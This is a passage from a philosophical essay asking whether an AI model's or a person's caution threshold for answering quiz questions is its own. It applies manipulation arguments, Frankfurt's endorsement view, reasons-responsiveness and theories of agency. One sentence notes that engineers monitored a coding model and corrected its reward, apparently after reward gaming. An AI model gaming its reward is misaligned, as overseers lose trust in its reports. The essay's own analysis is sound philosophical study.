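| 3 | He grows up in a community that encourages selfish reasoning | D grows up in a school that punishes mistakes severely |
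| 4 | Ordinary causes lead him to the same decision | Ordinary genes and experiences leave D minding mistakes that much |

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects Plum's responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the fourth either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible is that causes beyond his control determine his decision in all four cases.

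The first case works only if Plum still acts as an agent. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore supposes that the neuroscientists induce just enough selfishness to guarantee the killing, which is 15 units on an invented scale. If Plum had just heard about an unusually large pay rise, the killing would have required 16 units, so he would have refrained. This means he isn't acting on an irresistible urge and would still respond to some reasons.

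The threshold version can meet the same condition. Suppose D is 75% sure of an answer. If a mistake feels like losing 2 points, D's threshold is 0.67 and D answers. At 3 points the threshold equals D's confidence, and at 4 it rises to 0.80, so D leaves the question blank. Even with the 4-point loss, D would answer if it were 85% sure, or if a correct answer earned 2 points instead of 1, which would lower the threshold to 4/(2 + 4), or 0.67. D is weighing gains and losses as before, but someone else has just implanted the size of the loss.

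Many people will say that the blank is the neuroscientists' doing in the first case and D's in the fourth. Nobody dies in these cases, so a wish to blame the right person is less likely to distort the judgement. But it is hard to say where D's caution becomes D's own. B's history most resembles a mixture of the second and third cases, because its developers wanted it to be cautious and used rewards to make it so.

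In Alfred Mele's version, a goddess named Diana creates a zygote in a woman. Diana knows the whole state of the universe and its laws, and she arranges the zygote's atoms so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular act 30 years later. Ernie grows up sane and self-controlled and performs the act after careful thought. If Diana's design means that Ernie isn't responsible, and his zygote doesn't differ in any relevant way from others in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is responsible. Mele doesn't endorse this conclusion, because he is undecided about whether Diana's design means that Ernie isn't responsible.

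Diana could just as well have wanted Ernie to leave one quiz question blank. Like B's developers, she does all her work before the decision, but unlike them, she can foresee it. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that perfect prediction isn't possible even in a deterministic world with laws like ours, so the manipulation argument can't assume it. This is only limited help to B. De Marco and Cyr describe cases in which a manipulated person might, by chance, faint before deciding, so the manipulator can't be certain of success, yet the person still doesn't seem responsible.

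### Accepting manipulation, or finding a difference

Michael McKenna replies by starting with the fourth case, the ordinary one. As De Marco and Cyr describe his reply, an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, and so should be undecided about it. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should also be undecided about the first case. McKenna also thinks our intuitions are unreliable in circumstances so unlike those in which they developed. He points out that real people sometimes change radically without planning to, for example when they become parents or convert to a religion.

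Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, treats Mele's story the same way. He begins with a couple who conceive Ernie by accident, then supposes that they wanted a child, and then that they wanted one who would perform this very act. None of these changes seems to affect Ernie's responsibility 30 years later, and replacing the couple with Diana shouldn't either. Fischer regards the result as a stalemate because the verdict depends on which story comes first. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, adds that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases don't support Mele's argument.

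In McKenna's view, a person whose values someone altered in mid-life may be as responsible as anyone for acting on them, but other people can also be responsible for having become the kind of person they are. B could then be in control of each refusal while having no part in how cautious it became. D may have had some part in how cautious it became, at least in the fourth case.

Many people still find it incredible that Plum is responsible in the first case, which is the main drawback of McKenna's approach. Others therefore look for a relevant difference between manipulators and blind causes. Gideon Yaffe proposes that a manipulator keeps track of the victim and would correct any departure from the plan, whereas a victim of mere bad luck could stray uncorrected. Cursor's engineers fit this description of a manipulator because they monitored Composer and corrected its reward.

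But De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, object that the victim would seem no freer if the manipulator died immediately after the operation. Similarly, it would be strange if the threshold became B's own when its developers went bankrupt. They also describe a kind woman whose values change overnight because of an electromagnetic storm. Nobody planned the change, but she seems no more responsible for what she does next than someone whose values a team of psychologists replaced.

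Turyn instead draws the line between the first and second cases, using the idea of a mask. Bubble wrap around a glass can stop it from breaking while leaving it as fragile as before. Turyn argues that Plum similarly keeps his ability to decide for reasons in the first case, but the neuroscientists interfere with it. Determinism alone doesn't interfere with an ability in this way.

Turyn's account is about people, but extending it to models would distinguish A from B. The program around A's model blocks an answer, but the model remains just as disposed to give it. B's training changed the disposition itself, so there is no longer a disposition to mask. This explains why A's threshold seems foreign to the model even if B's developers picked the equivalent number. It doesn't follow that B owns its threshold, since the neuroscientists in the second case also gave Plum his dispositions.

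### People's costs come from outside too

People don't choose from scratch how much mistakes matter to them. Natural selection presumably gave us a dislike of loss, and parents and teachers taught some of us to dread being wrong. In Haifa, the experimenters set the penalties. If a threshold couldn't be one's own when something outside determined how much mistakes matter, none of the students would have had a threshold of their own. Anyone who thinks the students did have their own thresholds can't deny that B has one merely because its developers chose the penalty.

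This parity argument removes an objection but gives no positive reason to think that B's threshold is its own. It also removes the objection for A, whose threshold likewise reflects costs that someone else set. If A's control isn't its own, the reason must be something other than where the costs came from.

Sripada and Pereboom could accept the parity and conclude that neither people nor machines pass. But they mainly target the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) contrasts this with attributability, which requires only that an action reflect the agent's own self. Sceptics about blame can accept attributability, so they can say that the timidity is D's while denying that D deserves blame for it.

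The outside influences also differ in how much they determine. Sripada explains how someone might become devoted to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Biology gives the person a liking for company and for displays of athleticism, and watching games with a father and friends turns that liking into an attachment to this team. Natural selection did not fix any attitude to football or quizzes in particular, but B's developers assigned a numerical value to exactly the kind of mistake that B's threshold governs. D could have become bold or timid about quizzes from much the same starting point, whereas an ideal learner trained with B's rewards could only end up with a threshold of 0.8.

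Another difference may be whether one can revise the costs themselves, rather than only adjust a threshold to new costs, as even a short program can. D might decide that the points are worthless and guess for fun. Over a longer period, students who see that fear of mistakes is holding them back can practise answering when they are only fairly sure, until being wrong bothers them less. Some participants in Arnold and colleagues' experiments returned to their old caution, which suggests that this kind of change can be slow.

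Mele gives an extreme version of this contrast. His character Chuck once had qualms about torturing animals and deliberately got rid of them. Psychologists later copy his values into a kind woman, Sally, while she sleeps. Both go on to kill, and many people hold only Chuck responsible, presumably in part because he helped make himself who he is. Sripada could reply that Chuck needed some earlier desire to start the process. He did, but that means only that nobody revises how much every kind of mistake counts all at once. A reasonable test would be whether a system can change how much a mistake counts in light of something else that matters to it.

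The experiments on penalties and thresholds didn't include such a test. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to adjust to penalties, but they supplied every penalty themselves. A request for short replies undid the caution of Moon's model, but it gave the model no reason to think that mistakes had become less serious.

To test this directly, researchers could tell a model that the penalty in its prompt is a typing error and that wrong answers here do no harm. In another version, they could set no penalty for mistakes but tell the model that a nurse will act on its answer and that a wrong dose could injure a patient. A model that required less confidence in the first case and more in the second would be judging the stated penalties by other concerns. Those concerns would come from its training, as D's come from upbringing, so their origin wouldn't count against the model. But if its weights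 were frozen and it kept no notes, the change would end with the conversation, whereas students who have stopped dreading mistakes are still bolder at the next exam.

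## What owning a threshold would require

Students who practise answering until mistakes bother them less are changing a disposition they would rather not have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that taking sides among one's own desires in this way makes someone a person. Applied to thresholds, his view suggests that caution is one's own when one approves of it. Other philosophers set quite different requirements, and their accounts disagree most about Models B and C.

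### Approving of one's own caution

Sider lists Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as answer a question, and a person's will is the desire that produces the action. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. A teacher who wanted to dread mistakes to understand nervous students, but didn't want that dread to determine what they do, would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

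Frankfurt's main example is addiction. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, would rather act on the desire to abstain, and takes the drug anyway. A willing addict is glad to act on the craving, and a wanton addict doesn't care which desire they act on. For Frankfurt, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want. The willing addict lacks this freedom, because they would have acted on the craving even if they had wanted not to, but they still take the drug freely and are responsible for taking it.

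In a person, a threshold may result from two desires, though it isn't a desire itself. Suppose D is 75% sure of an answer. D would like the point but wants more strongly to avoid being wrong, and so leaves the answer blank. To endorse the threshold is to want the desire to avoid being wrong to be the stronger one at about this level of doubt. D doesn't have to know that the threshold is 0.8, only to be content, looking back, with having left the answer blank.

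People with identical thresholds can therefore differ in whether they own them. One person thinks such caution is sensible. Another thinks it is foolish and resolves to guess more, but still leaves the next doubtful question blank. Many others have never thought about it. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of teaching notes, an addict who forms no second-order volition about the addiction acts wantonly in that respect. By this standard, most people act wantonly when they take a quiz, since few consider how sure they ought to be before answering. If ownership requires actual endorsement, people do not own much of their ordinary caution. It may be enough that they would endorse it if asked, but asking might create the attitude instead of revealing it.

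The model in System A has no attitude to the number in the file, and the engineer's approval of that number isn't the model's. If asked about its caution, Model B or C might at least reply that it prefers to decline when it is unsure. This reply is weak evidence of endorsement, because developers can train a model to write approvingly about any threshold, and it might give the same reply whether its threshold was 0.5 or 0.95.

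*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) explains why looking inside the model doesn't yet settle the matter. Some researchers have tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, but their methods fail on changes as simple as negating a sentence. Others use the probability that the model will assent to a statement, which works only if the model's sole aim is to tell the truth. Otherwise, the probability shows what the model is likely to write, which may not be what it believes. This pessimism rests on studies from 2022 to 2024, so better methods could overturn it.

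Fleig-Goldstein also argues, following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, that a commitment is more than a disposition, or even a disposition to acquire dispositions. Someone may be prone to develop a habit of compulsively scrolling social media without thinking they ought to. Similarly, a model that readily becomes more cautious with further training isn't thereby committed to caution. Committed agents criticise themselves or accept criticism from others when they fall short, and are prepared to do better.

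Fleig-Goldstein proposes detecting commitments from behaviour by checking whether a system, when its limits change, adjusts how it thinks so that it still performs as well as those limits allow. Suppose a model suddenly has half its usual room for reasoning, so it makes more mistakes on hard problems. If it is committed to accuracy, it should decline more of those problems or save some of the room for checking. Moon's trained model did the opposite and lost its caution when asked for short replies.

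The test may be too easy, however. A chess program that searches less deeply when its clock runs low does a little of what Fleig-Goldstein describes, and few people would call it committed to winning. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that a commitment is stronger when the system can cope with a wider range of limits. But then passing the test in one narrow setting shows very little about whether a model endorses its threshold.

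### Responding to reasons

Approval can also come from outside. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagines a surgeon who secretly gives him new desires and second-order approval of them, in a form that responds to good reasons for and against. Bratman suggests that the surgeon may have produced a responsible agent. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza disagree. In their 1998 account, responsibility depends partly on how someone came to act as they do.

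They hold that responsibility requires guidance control, which means that an action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) gives the example of a driver who turns right without knowing that the steering is faulty and that the car would have gone right even if the driver had tried to turn left. The driver still guides the car to the right. In the same way, D can be in control of leaving a question blank even if D's answer button has just stopped working.

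Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain moderate reasons-responsiveness in terms of how an agent would respond in other situations where the same kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently. The agent must recognise the reason in a range of these situations that forms an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons the agent can recognise must be moral. In at least one situation, the agent must also act differently because of the reason.

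Suppose someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would recognise that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. This pattern makes no sense, so the buyer fails the test. OLMo 3 behaved almost as oddly in Moon's study, where it declined some questions under a loose threshold and answered them under a strict one. D passes easily. With a confidence of 0.75 and a penalty of 4, D leaves the question blank, but it would recognise a penalty of 1 as a good reason to answer, and would answer. D would also recognise that a wrong dose could injure a patient, which is a moral reason to be careful. Fischer and Ravizza include moral reasons because their subject is moral responsibility. One could drop that requirement for a quiz threshold.

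The results for A, B and C depend on what counts as the same kind of mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly "way". In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) admit that they have no worked-out theory of when two mechanisms are the same. They rely on clear cases, such as the difference between ordinary reasoning and reasoning that someone controls by electrically stimulating the brain.

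With A's line of code and B's weights held fixed, both systems respond to doubt, which is one kind of reason not to answer, but not to a change in the penalty for error. A mechanism that included the engineer or the developers would respond to such a change, but it would not belong to A or B alone. C's weights stay the same when its prompt changes, so it is natural to say that the same mechanism now has different information. If C really adjusts to stated penalties, it passes this part of the test.

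Acting differently in a single situation is a low bar. Fischer and Ravizza set it there because they think a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Mele objects with the example of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving the house that he misses his daughter's wedding, and who would have gone out only if the house had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home, though they wouldn't blame him for it. By the same reasoning, students who would risk a doubtful answer only to avoid expulsion are responsible for leaving questions blank.

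Todd and Tognazzini find a gap in the other part of the test, which concerns recognising reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. Tony recognises plenty of reasons in a mostly understandable pattern, so he seems to pass, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. One repair they consider is to require that the agent can recognise the reason actually present.

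This repair matters for models because they can fail to respond to whole types of reason. After training, Moon's model became more careful when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but not when it stated a larger penalty. Its caution may therefore be reasons-responsive in a quiz that states thresholds but not in the quiz that C is taking. So a verdict about C has to specify which reasons the researchers tested it on.

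### Taking responsibility

A mechanism could respond well to reasons and still be the work of a secret manipulator. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the mechanism must be the agent's own, and that agents make it their own by taking responsibility for it. In their example, Mary has always supported a right to abortion. Then a surgeon secretly implants the opposite values in her, along with approval of them. She would still change her mind for good reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think she isn't responsible at first for acting on the new values, but could become responsible, perhaps quite soon, if she found out about the surgery and accepted the result.

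Taking responsibility means having certain beliefs about oneself. As they grow up, people come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or resent them for those choices. D presumably acquired these beliefs about ordinary reasoning long before the quiz. Since D uses the same reasoning to decide which questions to answer, D doesn't need a separate opinion about the threshold. This makes the account more realistic about people than one that requires them to have endorsed each disposition.

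It is much harder to see how B or C could meet this condition. After a mistake, a chatbot may write that it should have admitted it wasn't sure. But Fischer stresses that saying certain things isn't enough without having the beliefs. Whether a language model believes it is a fair target for criticism is at least as uncertain as whether it has second-order desires.

B's history doesn't rule out ownership on this account. Pereboom reports that Fischer thinks direct manipulation just before a decision removes responsibility, while design at the start of an agent's life doesn't. B's developers trained its threshold before anyone used the model, which looks more like initial design. But if B was already an agent after learning to predict text, the later training with penalties looks more like Mary's surgery.

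The requirement that an agent take responsibility is also the most disputed part of the account. Mele describes Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Phil still plans, cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza reply that he resembles a sailor who knows the rudder is broken, because he doesn't see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. The comparison is hard to accept for Phil's quiz answers, which he could choose as carefully as anyone. Fischer has since written that he could drop this condition if necessary. Dropping it would remove one obstacle to C owning its threshold. It would also remove one for any agent whose values came from a surgeon, though something else in the agent's history could still rule out ownership.

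### A mechanism learned by acting

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) considers a thin kind of agency that requires less than this. The agent has to own the mechanism that leads to its actions, but not its reasons for them. Räz argues that it can acquire this ownership only by learning.

His example is a reinforcement-learning model called projective simulation. It consists of a network of nodes, some for what the model perceives and some for what it can do. In a simple game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the model has to move the same way to block the attack. The model starts without any information about what the arrows mean. Each connection from an arrow to a move has a weight of 1, and the probability of a move is its weight divided by the total for that arrow, so both moves begin at 50%. After each round, the weights change according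 to the rule

new weight = old weight − γ(old weight − 1) + reward,

which adds the reward only to the connection the model has just used. The number γ sets how fast the model forgets. If γ is 0 and each successful block earns a reward of 1, eight successes after a right arrow raise the weight of moving right from 1 to 9. The model then moves right with a probability of 9/10 when it sees that arrow.

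In a version for the quiz, the model could perceive two levels of confidence, 0.7 and 0.9, and choose between answering and declining. The weights need rewards that aren't negative, so we add 4 points to every score, which gives 5 for a correct answer, 4 for declining and 0 for a mistake. At a confidence of 0.7, answering earns 3.5 on average and declining earns 4. At 0.9, answering earns 4.5 on average and declining still earns 4. If it doesn't forget, the model would slowly learn to decline at the lower level and answer at the higher one, so it would have a threshold between them that nobody had typed in.

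Räz argues that the model's move in the first round isn't an action, because the designers and a random number generator account for everything the model does. After training, on Räz's account, the probabilities come from the model's own successes and failures rather than from the designers' choice or chance, and in this sense they are up to the model. A program with the correct moves built in would play perfectly from the start, but its mechanism would still be the designers'.

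Räz requires that even an agent in the thin sense have a mechanism that can change through contact with the environment, not just behavior that depends on the past. He describes an improved program that tries a move, repeats it if it earns a reward and switches if it doesn't. This program can cope when the arrows change their meaning, but he denies that it is an agent even in the thin sense, because the designers have fixed its response to every possible history.

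This distinction is weaker than it seems. Designers also wrote the rule that updates the weights in projective simulation, and that rule fixes the probability of each move after every possible history. One could even describe the improved program as a learner whose weights jump between 0 and 1. Räz accepts that designers still choose the network's structure and learning rule, but he answers that engineers can hand over more of the design to the model, for example by letting it add nodes for categories such as colour and direction. The remaining doubts would then be about how much control the model has, not whether it could have any.

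The ability to generalise matters particularly for B. In one of Räz's scenarios, every arrow comes in a colour new to the model. The basic model treats each arrow as new and keeps guessing, while a model that can group arrows by direction learns to respond correctly. B's quiz questions are new in much the same way, so what it learned in training can govern its answers only because it detects signs of doubt that new questions share with old ones.

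By Räz's standard, A doesn't own its threshold, but B does, and so does D, since people learn to weigh risks by taking them. C is harder to place because it never trained under this penalty. Its general ability to turn a stated penalty into caution presumably came from training, but much of that training may have consisted of predicting text that people wrote. Räz has in mind a system that learns from the results of its own behaviour, so whether C owns its threshold depends on details of its training that the quiz doesn't give.

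### A norm that comes from staying alive

B learned to avoid mistakes, but nothing bad happens to B when it makes one. On the account in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), this is a reason to deny that B is an agent at all. The paper sets three conditions for agency. An agent must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interactions with its environment. And it must regulate this activity by a norm that comes from the system itself.

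Their examples show that a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting all of them. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors follow no norm. A kitten needs to stay warm, so the norm is the kitten's, but when its mother warms it, she is the source of the activity. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it swims for the sake of processes that keep it alive.

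The full definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and helps at least one other to continue. Any process cut off from the network would tend to run down. This gives the system something it ought to do, whatever anyone wants, because otherwise it will fall apart. An agent is a system of this kind that adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

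An animal deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar berry can be harmed by a mistake, and that vulnerability is part of being that animal. In the first three cases in the quiz, a wrong answer loses 4 points but doesn't affect anything that keeps the system running. Putting a model in a robot that loses battery charge with each mistake wouldn't be enough either, because an engineer would have chosen how much charge it loses, and the robot's chips don't decay when someone switches it off.

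Moving the threshold inside the network wouldn't make it the system's own either. Barandiaran and colleagues write in a footnote that a part which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the system, is an external constraint on that system. A's number is clearly such a constraint, and it would still be one if an engineer copied it into the model's weights. B's frozen threshold may be one too.

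One could object that no current artefact passes, including robots and programs that researchers routinely call agents. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices instead of chemical reactions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, but the 2009 definition allows for an artificial agent whose organisation is similarly at risk.

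They need this flexibility for people too, because D's quiz score has no effect on D's survival. They allow that a person can adopt a social norm and that success or failure can then affect the person's socially constructed identity. Someone who thinks of themselves as careful might leave a question blank partly to stay that way. But if a self-image counts as something an agent maintains, it is less obvious that a model could never have one. The model's habits would have to support one another and weaken if the model stopped acting on them, so a written description of a careful assistant would not be enough. Habits can't weaken in a model with frozen weights, whatever it does.

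### Agency in five dimensions

These disagreements may partly reflect a search for one property where there are several. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions on which a system can score higher or lower:

- Goal-directedness means seeking out certain states in many kinds of situation. More demanding forms involve working out the value of an action from its likely outcomes.
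- Autonomy means starting to act without a prompt from someone else and, at higher levels, relying on learning more than on what a designer put in.
- Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's help.
- Planning means making decisions that build on one another over time, with a learned sense of which steps are useful for later ones.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and then endorse or revise them, is enough for this, though Dung leaves open whether it is necessary.

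The dimensions explain why B and C are hard to rank. B scores higher than A on autonomy because its caution came from training rather than from a number an engineer set. But B's caution resembles a habit, since it learned which responses to prefer and needn't represent how bad a mistake would be. Researchers test whether an animal is acting from habit by making a reward less valuable and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If C's behaviour changes in an equivalent test that varies the penalties, its control is more goal-directed than B's. Dung holds that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. B would then be ahead on one dimension and C on another, so neither would have more agency than the other.

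However, Dung's account describes whole systems, and a strong agent can have a threshold that isn't its own. Suppose a filter deletes any of D's answers with a stated confidence below 0.8. D would still score highly on most of the dimensions, but the filter would belong to whoever installed it. The profile can show whether a system could own a threshold. We still need to know how a particular threshold relates to the rest of the system, as the other accounts require, to tell whether the system owns it.

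An asterisk in the table marks verdicts that depend on disputed or unknown facts about the model, such as whether it has beliefs about itself or really adjusts to stated penalties.

| Requirement | A, configuration file | B, trained with a penalty of 4 | C, penalty in the prompt | D, a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent endorses the caution | No | Unclear* | Unclear* | Yes, if D has or would form a view |
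| The mechanism responds to reasons, including costs | No | No | Yes* | Yes |
| The agent has taken responsibility for the mechanism | No | Probably not* | Probably not* | Yes |
| The agent acquired the mechanism by learning | No | Yes | Possibly* | Yes |
| The norm comes from the system's own self-maintenance | No | No | No | Yes, if a self-image counts |
| The system scores highly on Dung's dimensions | No | Somewhat on autonomy | Somewhat on goal-directedness* | Yes |
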